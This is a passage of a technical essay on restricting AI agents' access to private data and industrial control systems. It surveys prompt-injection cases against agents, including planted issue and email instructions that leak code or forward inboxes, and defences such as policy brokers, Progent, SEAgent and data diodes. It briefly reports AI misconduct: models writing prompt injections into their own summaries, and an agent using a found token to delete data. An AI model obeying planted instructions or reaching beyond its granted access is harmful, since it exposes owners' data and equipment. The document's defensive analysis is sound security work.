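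The database normally restricts which rows each user can read, but the agent's role was exempt. Supabase's read-only mode would have blocked the last step, because adding a message is a write. But the agent could still have read the tokens and passed them on through another tool.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accepts this point, calling prompt injection the "number one concern" even in read-only mode. It adds that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, though it acknowledges that many people building applications with AI have no separate development database. Supabase's current documentation repeats this advice, and the company recommends read-only mode for anyone who must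 use real data.

Reading can also lead to more access. Supabase's tool for retrieving service logs is on by default, and Supabase doesn't list it among the tools that read-only mode disables. If a program has written a password to its log, an agent that reads the log has the password. The agent may then be able to log in elsewhere with permission to write, as the agent at PocketOS did with a token from a file.

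The read-only restriction itself may fail. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) describes a fault in an MCP server for PostgreSQL databases. The server checked queries against an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, so text from an attacker could lead to changes in the data. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reported that a weakness in the same check could let an attacker run commands on the computer hosting the database, if the customer managed that computer. AWS fixed both faults in a new version.

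Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found a similar problem in an earlier server, Anthropic's sample server for PostgreSQL, where queries could escape the read-only restriction. After Anthropic had retired the server, people were still downloading one package of it about 21,000 times a week.

In both cases, the program in front of the database enforced the restriction, while the database account behind it might allow much more. AWS recommends giving the server an account that can read only the tables the agent needs, so that the database rejects everything else. AWS also warns that the most powerful accounts can read the tables where PostgreSQL stores credentials, so even a perfect block on writing would leave those credentials exposed.

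### What the agent has already read

Revoking an agent's read access stops further reading, but the text it has already read stays in its context. Suppose an agent reads a private repository and the repository's owner then revokes its access. If the agent later reads a planted issue and can still open a public pull request, it can publish the private code from its context.

Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that a session should count as holding private data until someone discards its context, even after the permission has expired. In their design, such a session couldn't write to a public repository if it had also read untrusted content.

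The order of the work also matters. Meta suggests that an agent can research something on the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens private data. A planted instruction may still be in its context, but the agent cannot send the data out. The reverse order is unsafe unless the agent starts a fresh context before going online.

Starting a new session works well when the next task doesn't need the private data. For example, an agent that has finished repairing private code can answer public issues in a new session with nothing private to reveal. A new session doesn't help if it has to read the same data, such as when the agent moves code from a private repository to a public one. In that case, Parkinson and colleagues would require either the owner's approval or a trusted process that removes the sensitive parts before passing the rest to a separate session.

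Nothing from the old session must remain in the agent's saved notes, memory or caches either. Many agents compact their context when it gets too long: the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. This can look like a fresh start, but the summary may still contain a salary or a planted instruction. Willison highlights a 2026 report in which OpenAI had caught models in training writing prompt injections to themselves in such summaries.

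Discarding the context also can't retrieve data the agent has already sent out, including data sent to the company that hosts the model. If that data included a password, the owner has to change it.

### The cost in useful work

These rules exclude many of the jobs that people want agents to do. Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that few people appreciate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can do. Bowley's examples include private data such as customer records and invoices, and untrusted inputs such as customers' emails and suppliers' documents. Much office work involves both and ends with a message to someone outside the company. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders has to read private records, read untrusted messages and send replies outside the company.

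Meta replies that a developer can usually narrow one property without abandoning the task. An email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, or read everything but send new messages only to trusted recipients. A person could also check each draft. Meta concedes that some popular uses fit poorly, such as background processes, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

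Requiring user approval protects data less well than removing the channel through which it could leak, since users may approve nearly every request without considering it. Some products also ask for approval less often now. Willison notes that Anthropic has made auto mode, which lets Claude Code skip many permission prompts, the default on several of its plans.

Willison justifies the restrictions by arguing that the alternatives don't work reliably enough. His *New prompt injection papers* describes an October 2025 study by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12. For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported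 attack success rates near zero, because they had tested against fixed examples.

Models have improved since then, but a low failure rate may still be too high for private data. Gray Swan measured a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 over 15 attempts. At that rate, someone who made 15 attempts at each of 100 companies could expect to steal data from two of them.

A less restrictive approach is to let an agent keep all three properties but control how data moves between its tools. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that does this. An administrator labels each tool and data source, for example as sensitive or untrusted. SEAgent records which information has reached the agent, and fixed rules then allow the next action, block it or ask the user. On GitHub, such a system could let the agent read both the public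 issue and the private code and block only the pull request.

In Ji and colleagues' tests, SEAgent blocked every attack and completed about as many tasks as an agent with no protection. An earlier system that isolated tools from each other completed up to 34% fewer. Because SEAgent's rules don't depend on a model recognising an attack, clever wording should help an attacker less than it did against the 12 defeated defences. But SEAgent does need accurate labels. If an administrator wrongly labels a web-fetching tool as unable to send data out, the agent can leak data through it without breaking any rule.

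## Brokers that grant access one request at a time

SEAgent's rules control where data can go after an agent has read it. A broker can apply rules before the data reaches the agent. The broker holds the credentials for the live system, so the agent can request data without having permission to fetch it itself.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent investigating the online shop's failed payments wants to know whether the failures come from one server. The broker offers it a tool called `list_failed_payments` and handles the request in eight steps:

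1. **Identity.** The agent identifies itself with its own credential, not the engineer's. This credential lets it contact the broker and nothing else.
2. **Stated task.** The request carries the number of a task that an engineer opened, "Find out why card payments are failing". The broker looks up the task in its own records. If the agent could write the description, a planted instruction could change it.
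3. **Policy check.** The rules for this task allow the tool for today's payments. The broker refuses any request that no rule allows.
4. **Short-lived credential.** The broker obtains a database credential that can read only the payments table and expires after five minutes. The agent never sees it.
5. **Query limits.** The broker runs a prepared query that stops after two seconds or 500 rows, which limits the load on a struggling database.
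6. **Redaction.** The broker removes names and card numbers and replaces each customer number with a stand-in.
7. **Reply.** The agent receives 312 rows, each with a time, a server and an error code, and a note listing the removed fields. Without the note, it might mistake a missing name for a symptom.
8. **Log entry.** The broker records the request, the rule that allowed it and what it returned.

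Microsoft recommends that each log entry record the agent's identity and role, the resource, the action, the time and the user the agent acted for, with an identifier that links the entry to other systems' records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) adds that the agent must not be able to modify the log. It cites a study of existing agent logs that rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so nobody could tell from them whether a person approved an action before it happened.

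The credential in step 4 expires quickly because most credentials work for anyone who holds them, as the token at PocketOS did. GitHub already issues apps tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. A stronger kind of token works only with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested such tokens with one valid request and seven misuses, including a stolen token, and the service handled all eight correctly.

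A credential's expiry time doesn't limit how much an agent can read before then, and five minutes may be enough to copy a customer table. It is also only a guess at when the task will end, so if the engineer closes the task after two minutes, the broker should revoke the credential then.

### Five places to narrow access

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names five places where an owner can apply least privilege. In the shop, they might work like this:

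- **Visible tools.** The agent sees the tool for listing failed payments but none for issuing refunds.
- **Each call.** The broker checks whether the current step needs the tool. Once the agent has found the fault and is writing its report, it may not need another query.
- **Arguments.** The agent can ask about today's payments, but not about last year's or those of a named customer.
- **Data returned.** The reply contains error codes and times, but no card numbers.
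- **Delegation.** If the agent asks a second agent to draw a graph, the second agent receives the hourly totals and no access to the database.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, and found that they restrict which tools an agent has but don't authorise each call by default.

Delegation is hard to review because agents can combine their permissions. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent without access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access. One agent can also write to a place that another reads. If the shop's diagnostic agent can add notes to support tickets, and a support agent acts on those notes, the diagnostic agent can influence refunds it has no permission to issue.

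Even with all five limits, an agent can piece together protected information from permitted answers. Suppose the broker gives totals but never individual records. The agent requests the total that customers on Mill Lane spent this year, and gets £4,310. It then requests the same total without number 12, and gets £3,900. The difference, £410, is what the household at number 12 spent. *Authorization Architectures* reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits an agent's cumulative use of information according to its task. A broker can cap queries or rows per task, but this example took only two queries.

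### Progent and rules written for each task

Someone has to write the rules for step 3, and the shop's engineers can't anticipate every question an agent will need to ask. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write the rules for each task, while ordinary code enforces them. A rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions, for example:

`allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }`

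This lets the agent send messages on Slack, but only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read the 20 latest emails, look up the user's Slack name and send a message. When the agent learns that the name is "alice", the model restricts the recipient to that name. One of the 20 emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The policy has no rule for sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

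The planted instruction and the user's real instructions both reached the agent through email, and both required more access. Progent therefore separates policy updates that reduce access from those that add to it. If A(P) is the set of calls that a policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P′ allows no call that P doesn't. To check this, a solver, which is a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true together, looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval, so a model fooled by an attacker can propose a broader policy but can't apply it.

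Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agents remained about as useful. On a second benchmark, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

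The researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% rate doesn't measure the benefit of careful approval. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before reading any untrusted text. That policy alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. With manual approval the rate was zero, assuming the reviewer would reject any expansion that added an attacker's address.

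The policies in the AgentDojo tests also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. The tests show that such policies can stop harmful actions, but they do not measure how well an agent works when a policy restricts what it can read. With Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% succeeded with it.

### Later systems and what they cost in usefulness

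A later system, *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), keeps AI models out of the component that confines the agent, because a model can't offer rigorous guarantees. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope uses the fact that some permissions include others, then picks the sufficient set that scores lowest under a cost model. But there may be no single smallest set. An agent that needs one fact might get it by reading every field of one order or one field of every order. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to judge which is worse.

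*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to prevent two problems. Agents may have excessive permissions, which give an attacker more to exploit, or they may fail to use the tools a task requires. The system first checks what each tool actually does, then filters the available tools at every step.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with PAuth, which authorises exact operations. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Before the agent acts, Chase's server uses a model to translate the request into a formula for the one payment the request allows. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi, but asks the user about a payment of $101 or a payment to anybody else.

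PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in its developers' benchmark and blocked all 634 improper calls, but 100 tasks are too few to rule out occasional wrongful refusals. If PAuth wrongly refused 3% of such tasks, a random sample of 100 would still contain no refusals about 5% of the time. The design also assumes that the user's request is unambiguous and that every participating server has a model that can translate it correctly. These assumptions suit a payment better than an investigation, because a request like "Find out why payments are failing" doesn't specify which records the agent should read.

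On these benchmarks, precise rules interfered less with useful work than coarse ones did. In Progent's tests, a rival defence that removed whole tools before the task began blocked more useful work and stopped fewer attacks than Progent did. Ji and colleagues report that IsolateGPT, the tool-isolating system they compared with SEAgent, wrongly flagged up to 20% of legitimate activity in tasks that needed several tools.

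### Elastic least privilege

Progent detects that an update adds permissions, but doesn't measure how much power they give. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege", in which extra access uses up part of an agent's limited budget. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, suggested a similar idea in 2004, with risk tokens for people who used secret documents. Elastic least privilege is untested, and its worked example comes from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration.

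In that example, a user has 48 private code repositories on GitHub, maintains a public repository A and contributes to another, D. The design has five main parts:

- **Baseline:** the access the agent always has, at no cost. Here it can read the public issues on A and D.
- **Envelope:** the most it can obtain without the owner changing the policy. Here it can read and write code in all 50 repositories and open pull requests.
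- **Ceiling:** what it can never have, whatever its budget. Here this covers deletion, administrative changes and the three-way combination that Meta's Rule of Two forbids without supervision.
- **Lease:** the longest it can keep a permission before requesting it again, which is 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
- **Budget:** up to 600 units, refilling at 5 per minute. If the budget reaches zero, the agent loses everything above the baseline.

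The price of a permission depends first on its weight, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A multiplier then raises the price as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the combination that the session would hold if the broker granted its request. With one of the three Rule of Two properties, p is 1/3 and s is 1.5. With two, p is 2/3 and s is 3. With all three, p would be 1 and the price infinite, so the broker refuses the request before calculating a price.

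Repeated requests also cost more. Each request adds 0.25 to a repetition factor that multiplies the cost of the next one, and this addition halves every 30 minutes. The total cost per minute is s times the sum, over all permissions, of weight times repetition factor.

The first task in the example that needs more than the baseline is fixing a failing build in A. The session already contains untrusted content, because anyone can write a public issue, so reading A's code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Adding write access raises the total weight to 4. It also raises the multiplier to 3, because the agent could then change something public. Both permissions would therefore use 4 × 3 = 12 units per minute if requested together.

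The agent can see these prices before it chooses. It reads for six minutes to find the fault, then requests write access. The repeated request raises the total price to about 14 units per minute. The agent fixes the build six minutes later and gives up both permissions, having spent 93 units. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240 units.

The next task is to summarise the issues on D, one of which contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent starts requesting read access to private repositories, one per minute. The first uses 3.5 units per minute, and by the eighth the total is 49.3. When the agent tries to open a public pull request, the ceiling blocks it because the session already holds untrusted content and private data.

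The budget doesn't cover a ninth repository, so the broker sends the owner an approval request. It adds the agent's next 21 requests to that one, and the owner sees a single strange request for 22 private repositories during an issue summary. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories it had. The agent tries another pull request, which fails again because the private data is still in its context.

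### What the budget doesn't limit

The ceiling prevented the theft in this example. The budget only limited how long the agent could read each private repository, to between 11 and 18 minutes. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can happen in seconds.

An agent could also read more repositories on the same budget by giving up access to each one after a minute. Under the proposal's formulas and settings, it could read about 40 of the 48 private repositories before the broker asked the owner for help. The agent needed none of them to summarise the issues on D. An envelope limited to D for that task would have protected all 48, so the choice of envelope matters more here than the price.

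The ceiling depends on correct labels. If someone mislabels a tool as unable to communicate externally, the broker may permit the forbidden combination. The weights are uncertain too. In the companion experiment that put price labels on tools, Parkinson and colleagues asked an independent person to classify 150 tools as reading, writing or administering. The person agreed with the researchers' labels for 82% of the tools. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the person chose "administer" where the label was "write", a difference that would triple the price.

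That experiment had no budget or ceiling, and the labels often only delayed the use of a powerful tool. An enforced budget might work better, since an agent that wastes it can't finish the task. But an attacker could also plant an instruction that makes the agent use up its budget, which would stop legitimate work. The first thing to test is how often ordinary tasks would exceed the budget.

### How far to minimise reading

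An agent can't leak a field that the broker withholds, but that field may contain the answer the agent needs. Suppose an investigation needs ten kinds of data, and the policy's author has a 90% chance of anticipating each one. If these chances are independent, the agent gets everything it needs only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Otherwise, it has to ask for more or finish without some of the evidence.

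A refused agent may also look for another way to do the task. Progent's default refusal includes the advice "Please try other tools or arguments". This is sensible when every tool goes through the broker. On a laptop with forgotten tokens, it could encourage the kind of search that led to the deletion at PocketOS. A safer reply would include the name of the missing permission and instructions for requesting it.

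Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that frequent requests make human approval a weaker safeguard. Sharma and colleagues argue that people turn on automatic approval because they can't practically check a stream of low-level calls.

It helps to ask for approval less often. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates expanded the agent's permissions, and a person would have had to consider just those. For each request, *Authorization Architectures* recommends showing the person the exact operation, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request, and letting them approve it once, narrow it or refuse it. Parkinson and colleagues add that the explanation should come from the broker's records, because an attacker may control the agent's own account of why it needs access.

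An owner can provide data in three main ways, and the best choice depends on how much they know in advance.

**Fixed narrow access** suits a task that repeats. An agent that reports the number of failed payments every morning needs the same two columns each day, and nobody has to approve anything. The danger is that the agent's permissions grow with each new task. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build or test code), which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues against giving an agent every credential its role might need, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have.

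Access on request suits an investigation whose direction nobody can predict. The agent starts with minimal permissions and asks for more when necessary, as the Model Context Protocol recommends. The agent gets current data, and the owner gets a record of why the agent needed each item. However, a planted instruction could make the agent ask for more access, and the owner has to maintain a broker and be available to answer its questions.

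An extract prepared in advance works well for a narrow question about sensitive data, such as why 200 particular refunds failed last month. It needs no broker or approvals while the agent works. But if the extract leaves out data needed to find the cause, the agent has to notice the gap and someone has to prepare another extract.

To investigate the shop's outage, the engineers could first give the agent an extract of error codes, release times and connection counts, which contains no personal data. The agent could then request more through the broker, naming the explanation it wants to test. The engineers would need to approve only requests involving customers' details. The agent could begin at once, and the engineers would review a few important requests instead of dozens of trivial ones.

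### The broker as a target

A broker keeps in one place credentials that would otherwise be spread among many agents. That makes them easier to protect and replace, but an attacker who takes over the broker can use all of them. Microsoft points to serious flaws in the software around the Model Context Protocol, including one in MCP Inspector that reportedly let an attacker run commands without logging in.

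An attacker may not need to break in, because the broker can become a "confused deputy" that gives users access they shouldn't have. AWS warns against tools that don't pass on the user's identity, because every call then runs with the agent's permissions. Suppose a support worker is allowed to see only their own customers' records. If the broker checks only that a request came from the support agent, the worker can use the agent to get any customer's records. The broker has to check the user's permissions as well as the agent's.

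The policy can also be wrong. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that policy errors can create vulnerabilities or break legitimate functions. People notice broken functions quickly because work stops, but a rule that allows too much can remain in place for years.

Having a model write the policy saves work but gives attackers another target. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned in March that hostile tool results might cause Progent's update mechanism to relax its own restrictions. In Progent's May 2026 version, a model first decides whether an update is needed without seeing the tool's result, and the solver then catches any expansion of permissions. But the solver only compares the two policies, so if the first is too broad, it will accept a second that is just as broad. For sensitive data, a person should therefore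 write limits that no model can change. Progent supports such limits and applies them before the rules for each task.

A broker doesn't help if the agent can go around it. Progent can run as a separate program between an existing agent and its tools, but then it can't control tools built into the agent. Parkinson and colleagues assume that every route passes through the broker, and they call this the most demanding assumption in their design. *Authorization Architectures* describes a related trade-off. A check at the database is hard to bypass, but it often receives only a credential. Moving the check closer to the model lets it take the task into account but makes it easier to bypass.

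An owner can use both, with the broker checking the request against the task and the database enforcing its own limits on the broker's account. Microsoft likewise advises owners to have each downstream service recheck permissions on every call. The shop could also run separate brokers for payments and customer records, each with its own credentials, so that an attacker who took over one would not get the other. Each broker would be smaller and easier to check, but the engineers would have two to maintain.

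## Industrial control systems: sending data out to the AI

A broker needs a connection into the live system to fetch what an agent asks for. The owner of a power station, waterworks or factory has good reason to close even that connection, because a wrong command there moves machinery.

Operational technology (OT) refers to computers that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) describes its basic unit, the control loop. A sensor measures something, such as the pressure in a water main. A controller compares the measurement with the value the operators want, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve or a pump motor, which changes the pressure. The loop repeats every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others.

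An agent with write access could change a set point. The accidents described in the NIST guide include an operator typing 100 instead of 10. If an error like that spoiled orders in a shop's database, the owner could restore them from a backup, but in a plant it might burst a pipe and cause an injury that can't be undone. False information can also do harm, because operators who trust it may take the wrong action. Stouffer and colleagues therefore rank safety first, followed by integrity and availability, and then confidentiality.

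### What nine agencies recommend

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out how to use AI in such plants. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other government agencies: the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

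The agencies prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system, sending the readings or summaries the AI needs "without granting persistent inbound access". If the data has to reach a business network, they recommend a one-way transfer through an auditable staging buffer. Their aim is to keep the AI system from becoming a permanent route for attackers. They also accept "brokered" designs, so they don't rule out the kind of broker that businesses use.

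The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and property. Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent plausible information. The agencies don't rule out AI in control systems, where some controllers already run small predictive models to detect faults. But they want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice.

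The owner should also be able to bypass the AI and return to ordinary automation or manual operation. The agencies advise setting thresholds for this in advance, such as a minimum accuracy for the AI.

The document's guidance is voluntary and doesn't override existing law, so plants subject to binding rules, as large power grid operators are in the United States, must still follow them. The guidance is based on expert judgement, and the document contains no measurements of how much safer a plant becomes by following it.

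### From the sensor to the agent

A water works could combine the components that Stouffer and colleagues describe in this way:

1. A sensor on a pump measures its vibration, and the pump's controller reads the sensor.
2. A historian, which is a database of a plant's measurements over time, collects the readings. It sits in the control network, along with the operators' screens.
3. Software next to the historian calculates a summary every hour and hands it to a data diode.
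4. The diode carries the summary out of the control network.
5. Software on the other side writes it to a replica of the historian. The replica sits in a buffer network, which engineers call a demilitarised zone or DMZ. This separate network lies between the plant and the offices, so that no traffic passes directly from one to the other.
6. The agent, on the office network, queries the replica. A firewall lets it reach that database and nothing else in the buffer network.
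7. The agent sends its recommendation to a maintenance planner. If the plant needs a change, its own staff make it with their own tools.

A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at the plant's end and only a light detector at the office end, so the office has nothing to transmit with. A firewall can also block incoming traffic, but it relies on rules that someone can get wrong or an attacker can change. Stouffer and colleagues point out that nobody can reprogram a diode to work in both directions, because the hardware can't do it.

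The receiving side of a diode can't confirm that a message arrived. Most network software relies on these confirmations, so companies sell diodes together with programs on each side that imitate the machine on the other and keep the replica up to date. Stouffer and colleagues call this combination a unidirectional gateway. The replica can't ask for a lost summary to be resent, but if the summaries are numbered, the agent can tell an hour whose summary was lost from an hour in which the pump didn't run.

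Like a working copy, the diode doesn't keep the plant's data secret. An organisation that cares most about secrecy could install it the other way round, so that documents can come in but not leave.

### A pump that is about to fail

Suppose the pump's sensor takes 10,000 readings a second, or 36 million an hour. The plant reduces them to an average and a maximum, and adds the bearing temperature and the number of minutes the pump ran. The result is a reduced extract, one of the six levels of access.

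Over three weeks the average vibration rises from 2.8 to 4.5 millimetres per second, and the bearing gets six degrees warmer. The agent runs a forecasting program on these figures, reads in the maintenance records that the bearing is four years old, and recommends an inspection within ten days. A technician confirms the problem with a handheld meter, and the crew replaces the bearing during a planned stop.

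CISA and its partners work through a similar case, a fictional assessment of AI maintenance for an industrial generator. The goal is to detect failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. An hourly summary is usually recent enough for a warning that far ahead.

A summary of sensor readings can omit the sign of a fault. Suppose a chipped bearing in a pump knocks twice a second, and each knock lasts a thousandth of a second and is ten times as strong as the normal vibration. The knocks fill only 0.2% of the time, so the average rises by just 1.8%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. The highest value rises tenfold, but a single bump from a trolley could have the same effect. A count of strong readings would distinguish the 7,200 knocks in an hour from a single bump, but only if the summary's designer had included one.

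### What live readings and control would add

With the raw readings, the agent could work out the timing of the knocks, which can indicate which part is damaged. It could also notice faults that develop in minutes. A diode can carry raw readings as well as summaries, so this requires no inbound connection to the plant. The main drawbacks are that raw readings use more bandwidth and reveal more about the plant.

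At two bytes per reading, one sensor produces 160 kilobits per second, and 500 sensors produce 80 megabits per second. On a 100-megabit-per-second network, that would reach the generator assessment's limit of 80% of the bandwidth for data collection. A plant could instead send ten seconds of raw readings from each pump every hour. This would be 1/360 as much data and would still contain about 20 of the knocks.

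Raw readings also reveal more about the plant. CISA and its partners warn that measurements such as pressure and flow can give an outsider insight into what an organisation is doing, and that a model trained on these measurements may retain them longer than the plant would. They advise owners not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially models that another company hosts.

Pulling readings directly from the controllers is riskier than receiving them through a diode. Stouffer and colleagues warn that software that actively scans OT equipment may disturb it, and recommend testing such software on offline equipment first. An intruder could also use the connection. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports an isolated laboratory test in which AI agents with a path into control networks moved physical equipment within minutes.

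Control access would let the agent act on its forecast. It could slow the worn pump and start the spare overnight, which might prevent a failure before the crew arrives. But it could also start the spare while a technician has it open for repair, because the replica doesn't record where people are. The controller can handle the urgent case without a language model by stopping any pump that vibrates beyond a fixed limit. With that protection in place, a person can act on the forecast later, and control access adds little to justify its risk.

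### Questions that cannot go back

An investigator usually has follow-up questions. If the agent notices a jump in temperature at two in the morning, it may need the raw vibration data from the ten minutes before. It can query the replica as often as needed without burdening the plant, but the replica holds only what the plant has already sent, and the diode blocks any request for more.

One remedy is for software in the plant to always keep the last ten minutes of raw readings and send them out whenever a value crosses a limit, without waiting for the agent to ask. This works for the faults its designers expected. For other faults, the agent can ask a person in the control room to export the data. This may take hours, but it lets someone who knows the plant judge the request.

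A broker could answer the agent's requests within seconds, but it has to receive them, so the connection can no longer be physically one-way and its security depends on software again. Waiting for a person does little harm when a bearing will last another ten days. A broker is easier to justify when a fault is stopping production and the staff can't work out which data to send.

### When operators follow the advice

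With the diode in place, the agent can affect the plant only through the operator who reads its recommendations. If the operator always follows them, the agent's errors still reach the machinery, much as if the agent had delayed write access.

CISA and its partners tell owners to compare an AI system's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose the water works has 100 pumps and the agent checks each one weekly, making 5,200 checks a year. Ten pumps develop a fault, and the agent detects nine of them. If it also raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, or about 52 times a year, only about one alarm in seven is real. A crew that acted on every alarm would take apart healthy pumps about 52 times a year and might damage some, but if it learned to ignore the alarms, it would miss the nine real faults.

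A quick check at the pump avoids both outcomes. The agencies suggest training staff to verify an AI's output with other sensors or their own senses. A technician with a handheld meter can dismiss most false alarms in minutes. Checking at the pump also protects against false data. According to Stouffer and colleagues, many sensors cannot authenticate their readings, so an attacker inside the plant could forge readings, and the diode would transmit them like real ones.

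The tenth fault is more dangerous because the agent raises no alarm, so nobody has a recommendation to check. If the plant has stopped its regular inspections to save money, the pump will run until it breaks. Keeping some of those inspections would catch some of the faults the agent misses and let the owner measure how often it misses them.

Regular inspections are also the natural fallback if the agent stops working. The water keeps flowing because the pump's controller doesn't depend on the agent. A plant in which AI controls the equipment needs a more demanding fallback. Stouffer and colleagues describe moving in stages from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to fully manual operation.

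Running a plant manually requires people who still know how, and CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills. Many plants may already have too few people with them. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

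### The guidance of 2026

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and four of the other partners kept this position in their guidance on agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May 2026. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under the guidance, a person must approve any high-impact action, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. The guidance refers readers to the 2025 principles for the governance of AI in OT.

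The new guidance recommends extending an agent's access and autonomy in stages as evaluations support it, and reducing them after failures. This could eventually let agents do more than advise, but the guidance makes no exception for industrial plants. Read literally, it is stricter than the 2025 document. Forecasting a pump failure is probably a low-risk task, but if the plant's measurements count as sensitive, an owner who followed the guidance exactly couldn't give an agent even the hourly summaries.

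Later publications make similar recommendations. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls in August. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) adds that this advice is interim and that it warns against relying on a model's built-in safety features. Two voluntary US documents followed in October. One covers the isolated environments in which developers test their most advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The other lists ten practices for dealing with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

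Many plants lack more basic protection. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices were needlessly exposed to the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems. An industry coalition has asked CISA for binding security rules, but only for equipment that federal agencies own. At a water system with these weaknesses, a diode between the historian and an agent would protect very little, because an intruder could reach the pumps by another route.
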